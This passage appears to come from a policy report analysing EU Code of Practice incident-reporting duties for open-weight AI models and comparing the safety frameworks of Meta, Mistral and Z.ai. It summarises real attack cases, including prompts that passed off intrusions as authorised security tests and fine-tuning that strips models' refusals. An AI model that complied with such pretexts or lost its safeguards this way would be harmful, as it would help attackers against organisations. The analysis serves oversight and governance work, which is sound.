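Under Measure 9.1, signatories must consider using the Code's monitoring methods to find incidents. They must also review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

These sources are better at revealing harm than at identifying the model behind it. The OECD's incident database entry *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026) summarises how state-sponsored groups used AI to exploit software flaws and generate malicious tools, without naming a model. A developer searching the database for its own model's name would miss this entry.

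Signatories must also "facilitate" incident reporting by modifiers, companies that build on the model, users and others, either to the signatory or to the authorities. They do this by telling people about direct reporting channels, "if available". Signatories can hardly facilitate reporting without giving people somewhere to send a report, although "if available", read literally, might excuse a signatory that has never set up a channel.

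### The nine items

Measure 9.2 lists what signatories must track, document and report. The table shows how much of that information a developer could supply about a copy of its model running on someone else's machine.

| Item | What a developer without logs can supply |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Usually available from the victim or investigators |
| 2. Harm and victims | Usually available from the same sources |
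| 3. Chain of events | Partial; the model's role may stay unclear |
| 4. Model involved | Available only once someone identifies it; the exact derivative may stay uncertain |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Whatever investigators publish or share |
| 6. The developer's response | Available |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Available |
| 8. Root-cause analysis, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Available only if someone else kept the prompts and answers |
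| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, including near misses | Partial, from public sources |

A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

The eighth item, a root-cause analysis, is the hardest to provide. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used". A developer that hosts its model and keeps logs can look up the conversation, but a publisher of weights has to get it from the attacker's files, a company that ran the model, or the owner of a hijacked server.

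Signatories need only supply the nine items "to the best of their knowledge", and if they don't yet have some of the information, they record that in the report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, reads this as a duty to report what is known, not to "know the unknowable immediately".

That reading fits the initial report, which covers only the first seven items. The final report must cover all nine, and by then it may be clear that the developer will never get the inputs. The wording about best knowledge still applies, so the developer can leave the inputs out if it can't obtain them. But Measure 9.2 also requires it to investigate the incident's causes and effects. It has a good explanation for the gap if it asked the victim, the security firm and any known host for the prompts, but not if it asked nobody.

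One advantage of open weights is that if investigators recover the prompts, anyone, including the developer, can run them on the same weights and check whether they produce similar answers. If the attacker used a derivative, the developer needs that derivative's files, which is a good reason to save a copy before asking a platform to remove them.

The recital on incident reporting warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a signatory learns of an incident, so signatories need tracking processes in advance. Although a publisher can't log private use, it can keep every version it has released, record digital fingerprints of the files so investigators can recognise unaltered copies, and agree with inference providers on whom to contact when evidence needs to be preserved.

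The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. In act legal's view, one would expect the template to include a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A developer with large gaps in its information should state the report's status even without such a field, so that the AI Office doesn't mistake an initial report for a final one.

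### A breach discovered 40 days late

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

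Suppose an attacker uses a derivative of a signatory's systemic-risk model to break into a German software company on 1 March 2027 and steals its customers' records. Newspapers report the theft a week later without mentioning AI. On 10 April, 40 days after the breach, a security firm publishes the attacker's configuration files, which name the derivative. The signatory reads the files the same day.

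| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Breach |
| 8 March | First press reports, with no mention of AI |
| 10 April | Developer learns of its model's involvement |
| 15 April | Initial report due |
| 13 May | First intermediate report due |
| 10 June | Second intermediate report due |
| 20 June | Incident resolved, on the assumption that it can be |
| 19 August | Final report due |

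The intermediate dates assume that the developer files its initial report on the last permitted day, since updates on an unresolved incident are due at least every four weeks after that report. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Measure 9.4 requires the developer to keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. It would have to keep a final report dated 19 August 2027 until at least 19 August 2032.

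The AI Office receives the initial report 45 days after the breach, which is still on time. In the report, the developer can name the derivative and its parent model, attach the security firm's findings, and give the dates and the harm described in the victim's public statements. If the files also show which company ran the derivative for the attacker, the developer can use the seventh item to recommend that the AI Office ask that company to preserve its logs. That recommendation may be the most useful part of the report, because the company might have the inputs.

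If a researcher had sent the developer credible evidence earlier, on 20 March, the initial report would probably have been due on 25 March. The Code's wording is awkward because it requires a report when a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach, but counts the days from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. A well-founded suspicion should count as awareness, because otherwise a signatory could take as long as it liked to act on one.

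Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, has a stricter starting point. Its final deadline, usually 15 days, runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, even if it is still working out whether its system was the cause. Under a similar rule, the developer in the example might have had to report by 23 March, 15 days after the first newspaper stories. The developer could argue that nobody is aware of a serious incident in the Act's sense until they know an AI system was involved. The difference between the two starting points would matter most where investigators already suspected AI but hadn't identified the model.

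### When copies stay in circulation

The table assumes that the developer resolved the incident on 20 June. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved when the signatory has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The qualification "if possible" applies only to rectifying the harm.

The incident in the example arguably stays unresolved as long as anyone can run the derivative. The developer would then have to submit about 13 updates a year indefinitely, but would never be required to file a final report, so the AI Office might never receive the complete root-cause analysis.

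The definition doesn't require this. It depends on which measures the developer has adopted. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, which is possible while copies remain. The developer could ask platforms to remove the derivative, warn inference providers, and reassess the original model in light of the attack. If the reassessment showed the remaining risk was acceptable, the developer could reasonably treat the incident as resolved even though some copies were still in use.

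If the reassessment showed that the risk was unacceptable, the developer would find it much harder to justify calling the incident resolved, because it couldn't reduce the risk far enough when neither withdrawal nor recall reaches private copies. Continued updates would help the authorities, who might need to warn likely victims or ask hosts for help. The updates could be short, as the Code ties their level of detail to the severity of the incident.

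Further attacks with the same derivative are likely. If similar incidents occur within the reporting period of the first, the developer may include them in the same reports, provided it meets the first incident's deadlines. Grouping them saves paperwork and helps the AI Office see that one derivative is causing repeated harm. Attacks after that period need separate reports.

### How investigators identified open-weight models

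Security researchers documented several attacks in 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used open-weight models. The researchers usually identified the model from evidence the attackers left behind.

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to, or took data from, ten of them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed 13 of the operations to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and 12 to two versions of DeepSeek V4.

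Cairn logs the result of each action the model takes, and Unit 42 drew on those logs for its findings, including that the attackers accessed more than a million member records at a US teachers' union. Unit 42 also found the prompts, which falsely presented the attacks as authorised security tests, and reported that neither developer's models refused. The evidence for a root-cause analysis therefore existed, but first the attackers and then the investigators held it. The public account appeared on 12 November, at least six weeks after the operations, so the 40-day delay in the invented case is plausible.

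In an earlier campaign, a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek to choose targets and attempt break-ins. The campaign was discovered because a file server accidentally exposed the operation's contents. Unit 42's director of threat research told IT Brew that the team had read the attacker's configuration files and chat logs. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* attributes the discovery entirely to this mistake. The exposed files included API keys, so the attacker may have reached some models through hosted services, whose operators would then have received the prompts.

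The model's involvement in that campaign doesn't make every breach a reportable incident. Three manual attacks succeeded but none of the autonomous ones did, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The Commission's draft guidance, which doesn't apply to general-purpose models, treats an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the incident. By that test, the autonomous attacks look like near misses, and DeepSeek would be answerable for the successful breaches only if the model had helped prepare them.

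CrowdStrike, another security company, found four groups that had left their AI infrastructure openly accessible. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, says the attacks took place between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's hosted Claude, alongside open-weight DeepSeek models. Hosting evidently didn't prevent the attacks, but it gives the developer its own evidence of misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. DeepSeek can't do a comparable study of people who run its models privately.

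Malware can also reveal which model it uses. VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* gives a brief, second-hand account of a program called LAMEHUG that sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face. Requests to an online model leave a trail through its host, but there may be no trail if the malware runs the model locally.

ThreatDown (2026) used website code and network records to trace criminal AI services to suppliers including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such records can identify a supplier but may not show which model version answered a request or whether anyone was harmed. The model name in an attacker's configuration may also be wrong, because a reseller could have substituted another model.

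Attackers can also use AI models on other people's servers, which keeps them anonymous and avoids account bans, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI server and captured the full instructions of an attack tool that searches for exposed models. For an open-weight model, the inputs might then be on a computer whose owner doesn't know that an attack took place.

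The watermarks and model comparisons that Casper and colleagues describe help only if investigators can query the suspect model or inspect its weights. Investigators whose only evidence is a stolen password and malicious code on the victim's server can do neither.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba reported any of these incidents or took corrective measures. None of them has signed the Code, and Article 55 would require them to report only if the models involved had systemic risk. The AI Office also treats incident reports as confidential, so a lack of public reports doesn't prove that a developer didn't report an incident.

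### A clock that starts at awareness

The reporting deadline starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that searches less has fewer incidents to report. Suppose two developers' models are each involved in 20 serious incidents in a year. The first developer searches thoroughly and identifies 12, while the second barely searches and identifies three. The first has to investigate and report four times as many incidents, and its model looks more dangerous to anyone who compares the totals.

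Hosted developers also have a temptation to avoid looking for incidents, and they can do so by keeping fewer logs or reviewing them less often. But they have more chances to learn of an incident by accident, because requests pass through their systems. Scroxton (2026), in *Hugging Face ‘hacker’ was rogue OpenAI model*, reported that OpenAI's models were publicly identified as the intruder about a week after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A publisher of weights that avoids looking may never learn that its model was involved in an incident.

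Measure 9.1 limits this strategy because the duties to search outside sources and facilitate reporting apply before the developer knows of any incident. A signatory that never searched would breach the Code even if it missed no deadline. Commitment 9 also requires resources appropriate to the severity of an incident and the model's degree of involvement, so a large developer can't leave its reporting address unattended.

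The AI Office can check some of this because signatories must keep track of their risk-management processes and key decisions and provide the information on request. If researchers have published a case that names a signatory's model, the AI Office could ask when the signatory first saw the findings and what it did next. If the signatory said it had missed a case as widely reported as the Cairn operations, that would cast doubt on its search process.

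This check works only for incidents that someone else has already traced to a model. Most attackers in the documented cases left logs or servers exposed, and careful attackers will be missing from press coverage and the developer's reports. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of a model's safety. The AI Office would do better to compare what each developer searched, how quickly it followed up on leads, and how many publicly attributed incidents it missed.

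## What Meta, Mistral and Z.ai commit to and do

Meta, Mistral and Z.ai all publish the weights of large models, but they have made different promises about them. Mistral signed the Code, so it has accepted every duty described above for any systemic-risk model it releases. Meta refused to sign and follows its own framework, which it can change. Z.ai hasn't signed either, but it co-wrote non-binding recommendations for publishers of weights.

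### Meta's thresholds and release rule

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. For each area, Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent and the threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one biological scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work.

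Meta normally tests a model before adding safeguards. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model to one of three levels.

| Level | What puts a model there | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Its release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release it only after mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
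| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned form of release | The same rule for release; continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |

Under the first version, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model at the high level and would stop work on one at the critical level. Under the new version, it can go ahead at every level if its mitigations are good enough. But Meta also made the upper levels easier to reach. A model now usually only has to be a material factor in a scenario, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning it was the essential factor.

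The framework applies to what Meta calls Frontier AI. A model qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in one of the three risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, or if it matches a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It also qualifies if its training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold but below Meta's. A similar model today could be subject to the Article 55 duties without falling under Meta's framework, unless its capabilities qualified it.

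### What Meta promises to test before publishing weights

Meta presents the framework as one standard for open, API and closed releases, though the tests rightly vary with the form of release. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can only send prompts. If it plans to publish the weights, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could make it do. Meta has committed in advance to this test, which is close to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

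Some of the thresholds are public too, whereas OpenAI withheld its own even from METR. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category stays at moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high and holds the release until harder tests are finished. Meta would then confirm the high rating if, for example, the model broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

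The framework is less convincing on how to make a dangerous open-weight model safe. The mitigations it names for biology are refusals, which Meta can train into the model or add through a surrounding system. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a biological-weapons test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the attacked requests. Meta says it may require more if the way a model is released increases the risk, but it gives no separate figure for open weights.

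Meta's general rule that mitigations must withstand realistic attackers is a better safeguard against publishing a dangerous model. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, and every model in TamperBench stopped refusing harmful requests after some form of tampering. Refusals alone therefore shouldn't lower an open-weight model's risk rating from high to moderate. If Meta applies its rule strictly, it can publish only models that stay at moderate risk after retraining, or models with a more durable safeguard such as filtered training data. The framework doesn't state this explicitly, so much depends on how the two executives interpret it.

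Meta commits to little that applies once the weights are public. It promises to monitor malicious cyber use "across our products", which doesn't cover a copy on someone else's computer, and lists better monitoring after release as a subject for research. It also promises to look for incidents in internal and external sources and to report critical ones "as appropriate", but sets no deadlines like the Code's two to 15 days. It gives no plan for dangerous copies that people have already downloaded.

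### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first major model under the new framework, as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the tests in all three risk areas, the reasons for the launch and the security of the weights.

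Meta returned to publishing weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning it used the larger model to train the smaller one. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to the rising cost of running AI and companies' wish to control their own models.

Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, states that Glimmer isn't Frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. Only the chemical and biological rating came from testing Glimmer itself. The table compares Glimmer's results on four of the six tests with those of two models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3. All four models have open weights.

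| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests, and Meta concludes that publishing it is unlikely to enable new threats. This marginal-risk argument is strong for a model this small. It is weaker because Meta doesn't state in the card whether it retrained Glimmer to draw out more biological capability, as its framework would require before an open release of Frontier AI.

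Meta inferred the other two ratings, reasoning that Muse Spark 1.0 had received the same ones and that Glimmer is weaker. But Muse Spark 1.0 was a hosted model, and Meta's framework adds retraining to the cyber tests only when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model. Its ratings therefore may not reflect what someone could do with Glimmer after retraining it. The inference may still be right, since extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but testing a retrained Glimmer would have settled the question.

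Meta built its safeguards for Glimmer into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, respect privacy and resist malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. It advises companies to add their own guardrails. Meta ran some of its safety tests on Glimmer together with filters, so those results don't apply to someone who runs the model alone. The licence, Apache 2.0, doesn't list forbidden uses. The model card directs people to Meta's public Hugging Face page for feedback and bug reports. That is fine for bugs, but a hospital that suspected a model had helped someone attack it would probably want a private channel.

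None of this breaches the Code or, probably, the AI Act. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model of Glimmer's size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, not counting the compute Meta used for the larger model. The card is reasonably informative for a model that is probably out of scope.

### The larger open release

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, so it would cross the Act's threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens. If Meta used at least that many, it has had the Article 55 duties since the day of release.

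Arab 48, relaying a SiliconANGLE report, says Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training suited to use outside its own controls. The extra training is sensible because ordinary users will run the model without Meta's filters. But whether that training survives deliberate retraining matters most for the release decision.

Meta gives moving from a closed to an open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated preparedness report. This is a good rule because the evidence for a hosted Muse Spark can't automatically be applied to an open release, since people could use the hosted version only under Meta's supervision. An adequate update would show how the model performs after Meta has tried to retrain it for biology and hacking.

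Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Holding back the strongest model is the one measure that still works if every other safeguard fails. But a company trying to earn back its spending on AI would do the same, so the decision is weak evidence of how Meta weighs risk.

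### Mistral Large 4

Mistral first offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October with an announcement and a model card. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses about 52 billion of them per token. All the examples in the model card run it on eight graphics processors, so few people will run it at home.

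Formally, this was a staged release, which the Code gives as an example of a safety mitigation. Mistral had 23 days to watch how people used the hosted version before it released the weights and lost control of the copies. But it had announced the deadline for releasing the weights before those 23 days began. Staging is useful only if the developer is willing to delay the second stage, and a public promise makes a delay more embarrassing.

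Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. It reports that in its own tests the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate measured among open models. Measure 5.1 also requires mitigations to withstand fine-tuning attacks. The refusal rate is not evidence that Mistral's safeguards do so, because it describes the model before anyone has tampered with it.

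Large 4's licence allows people to retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral therefore has contracts with the inference providers that follow the rules, and could use them to require filters, logs and fast reporting of serious incidents. That would restore some of the control Mistral gave up by publishing the model. news.at doesn't report whether the contracts contain such terms. Mistral also gives selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised version.

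According to news.at, it is unclear from Mistral's documents whether Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. By the rule of thumb, it would cross the threshold after about 32 trillion training tokens. The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish should settle the question. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral had to give the AI Office a Model Report, and a report that covered only the API preview would not have been enough once the weights were public.

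### Why a missing document proves little

Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, doesn't guarantee that outsiders will find Mistral's Framework or Model Report online to check its compliance. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations.

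The measure also exempts a signatory from publishing a Model Report summary for any model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, and from publishing a Framework summary if all its models qualify. The AI Office still receives the Framework and the Model Reports themselves.

A signatory with no public Framework may therefore have a thorough one that only the AI Office has read. It may instead have no model above the threshold, and so no duties yet under the safety chapter, or it may be in breach. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from the company's website.

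For open-weight models, though, "necessary" should usually require the signatory to publish. A developer that hosts its model applies the safeguards itself, so the public can often do without the details. A developer that releases weights depends on inference providers, hosting platforms and downstream modifiers to reduce the risk, and they can't do that well without knowing what the developer tested and which safeguards it expects to fail. For example, a company deciding whether to put a filter in front of Large 4 would want to know how easily retraining removes the model's refusals. The signatory could still withhold the details of successful attacks.

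Large 4 would also struggle to qualify for the waiver. To qualify, a model can score at most slightly higher on benchmarks than its reference model. Mistral claims that Large 4 has the top score among Western open-weight models on a general capability index, so it would probably need a recent reference model. Most of the strongest recent models are hosted, and Mistral can't inspect their weights.

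Meta has promised more public reporting than Measure 10.2 requires of Mistral. It says it will publish a preparedness report for every Frontier AI release, open or closed, and explain any redactions as far as it safely can. But nobody can fine Meta for breaking its own framework, whereas the AI Office can treat a breach of the Code by Mistral as a sign that Mistral has also breached Article 55.

### The controls that Z.ai's framework gives up

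Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. It is meant for the small group of open-weight models near the frontier, and adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The earlier framework often assumes that the developer controls access to the model. For models of intermediate risk, it relies on checking customers' identities, restricting what goes through the API and overseeing where customers use the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai go through it stage by stage and flag what no longer works when the weights are open.

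The table sets the lost controls beside measures they recommend for similar purposes.

| Control that needs hosting | What they recommend for open weights |
|---|---|
| Checking who the users are | Identity checks by distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the model |
| Restricting inputs and outputs | Filtered training data, tamper-resistant training, and companion filters for those who will keep them |
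| Watching how people use the model | Abuse patterns on comparable hosted models, checks on public derivatives, watermarks and fingerprints |
| Reversing a release | Staged or restricted release beforehand; responses by the wider ecosystem afterwards |

Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that the substitutes in the first three rows are useful but weaker than the originals. The gap is largest in the last row. The two organisations sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, they write only that mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". They also propose shared early warnings and incident response, but they don't say who would run them or how quickly a developer should report.

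Their test for the green zone requires the risk to be broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that people may make from it, including versions stripped of their safeguards. A developer therefore can't reach the green zone by training its model to refuse. They also want developers to test again whenever the training data, tools or form of release changes, instead of relying on an earlier assessment. Meta's ratings for Glimmer would not meet that requirement because they were partly inferred from a hosted model.

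Elsewhere, Concordia AI and Z.ai are more lenient. They recommend the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, for releases that exceed the best closed models, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter treatment for those well behind. As closed models improve, the same open-weight model moves into a lighter category without becoming less dangerous. Concordia AI and Z.ai do warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases, and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

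### Four dimensions for setting the margin

Concordia AI and Z.ai propose four dimensions for judging how much more cautious a publisher of weights should be than a company that hosts its model.

The first is the deployment environment. Someone can deploy an open-weight model in a hospital or a bank without the developer's knowledge, so the developer has to plan for settings it wouldn't have approved.

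The second is the threat source, meaning who or what might trigger the harm. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. Publishing weights gives all four groups access at once. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and ordinary users can then download the result, so a developer that judged the risk from ordinary users by those users' skills alone would underestimate it.

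The third is enabling capability, which the developer must measure as the most that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. The fourth is societal resilience, or how well society can prevent or absorb the harm, for instance through fast software repairs or checks on orders of synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb.

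Resilience is a good addition because the same hacking skill does less damage where defenders repair flaws within days. Open weights can also increase resilience by giving defenders a strong model to work with. But Concordia AI and Z.ai don't say whose resilience counts, and a publisher can't choose which society receives its model. Someone who downloads it could attack both well-protected companies and a hospital with old software, and the hospital might be overwhelmed even if the companies could cope.

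They also give no scale for any of the four dimensions and recommend a "holistic judgment" instead, so two careful teams could apply the method to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A signatory couldn't use the method alone, since Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers for the four compulsory risks. It would work better for deciding how far below such a tier an open-weight model has to stay.

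### What Z.ai has done itself

Z.ai staff helped write the framework, which recommends practices to the industry but contains no statement that Z.ai has adopted them. The only Z.ai practice it describes is the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, citing the risk of misuse. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

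This is a better use of staging than a release with a fixed date, because Z.ai made publishing the weights depend on the evaluations. But the evidence is thin. The framework relies on a post by Z.ai on X and doesn't report what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release. GLM-5.3 is also only one case of staging, and it doesn't show whether Z.ai filters its training data, retrains its models to find the worst case or tracks derivatives. Evidence on those measures would be useful, because the attackers who used GLM 5.2 in the Cairn operations met no refusals, according to Unit 42.

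### Loss of control and other missing risks

Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control out of the risks they identify. They argue that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than a closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They adopt the earlier framework's red lines, which include loss of control, so a model that crossed one would still be in the red zone. But their document gives publishers no guidance on how to look for loss of control.

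Meta reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise. It expects loss of control to be about equally likely with any form of release, so it tests for this risk whichever form it plans. This is closer to the Code, which requires providers to assess loss of control and to determine whether the model's risk is acceptable. That risk can be too high even if publication doesn't increase it.

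The premise is also doubtful. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. A developer can usually switch off a hosted model that starts to misbehave. Publishing the weights may not make a model more likely to escape control, but the developer can no longer switch off every copy, so whoever runs each one has to notice the problem and act.

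| Compulsory risk under the Code | Meta's framework | Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological; the other two under study | Chemical and biological red lines |
| Loss of control | Covered | Red lines only |
| Cyber offence | Covered | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Only large-scale fraud and scams, under cybersecurity | Covered |

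Neither framework would currently satisfy the Code. Meta's omission of harmful manipulation may become a practical problem sooner, because Muse Spark Open could be above the compute threshold. Meta isn't bound by the Code's list of risks, but it would have to show the Commission by other means that it had assessed the model's systemic risks, and it would need a good reason for skipping one that every signatory has to assess.

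## How gap analyses grade open-weight developers

Much of the public comparison of Meta, Mistral and Z.ai comes from gap analyses. A gap analysis compares a developer's published framework or practice with a list of requirements and identifies what is missing. The result depends heavily on the list. Some lists include hosting-dependent criteria, which only a developer that controls the running model can meet, so a developer that releases its weights loses marks on them however careful it is. Three published analyses are relevant to open-weight developers. They refer to the Code but do not measure compliance with it.

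### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

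The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI didn't. Staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company, and gave the sheets to seven outside experts in AI research and governance.

Each expert gave the companies letter grades only in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

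Individual indicators have no scores, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much a company's grade fell because it published its weights.

### The grades of six companies

The table shows the five companies in the index that are best known for open weights, with xAI for comparison. An A is worth 4.0 points. Anthropic came first in the index with a C+ (2.66).

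| Company | Flagship weights public? | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | No | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | No | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
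| DeepSeek | Yes | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

An F covers a range of low scores. Mistral must have earned some points in the five domains it failed, because five zeros and a D- would average less than 0.2, which is below its actual average.

The experts graded each company mainly on its flagship model. In June 2026 Meta's flagship was the hosted Muse Spark, so its D+ is not a grade for an open release. That grade also predates Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Mistral's F predates Large 4, and Z.ai's D- predates the staged release of GLM-5.3.

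According to the risk-assessment sheet, Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them. That is a reasonable basis for releasing a hosted model. The entry became more important in October, when Meta published the weights of a related model, because users can try to train that model's refusals away. The index contains no judgement on whether they would succeed.

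### Why the experts graded them low

The Fs for risk assessment are mostly due to missing evidence. The sheet on biological and chemical risks lists no tests for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3, and no details of any tests for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but the institute's staff noted that the score was unrelated to risk assessment. Any of these companies could have tested its model before release and published the results, whether or not it planned to publish the weights.

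The safety-frameworks domain has the same problem. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public framework, so they earned credit only for signing general safety pledges, though Z.ai and Alibaba earned a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai published a framework with Concordia AI after the cut-off, but it might not have raised the grade much because it doesn't bind the company.

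Meta did better here because it had published a framework, and the experts praised its threat modelling. According to the grading sheet, the framework has numerical thresholds for cybersecurity but no capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, so one expert's complaint that it left "thresholds undisclosed" is only partly right.

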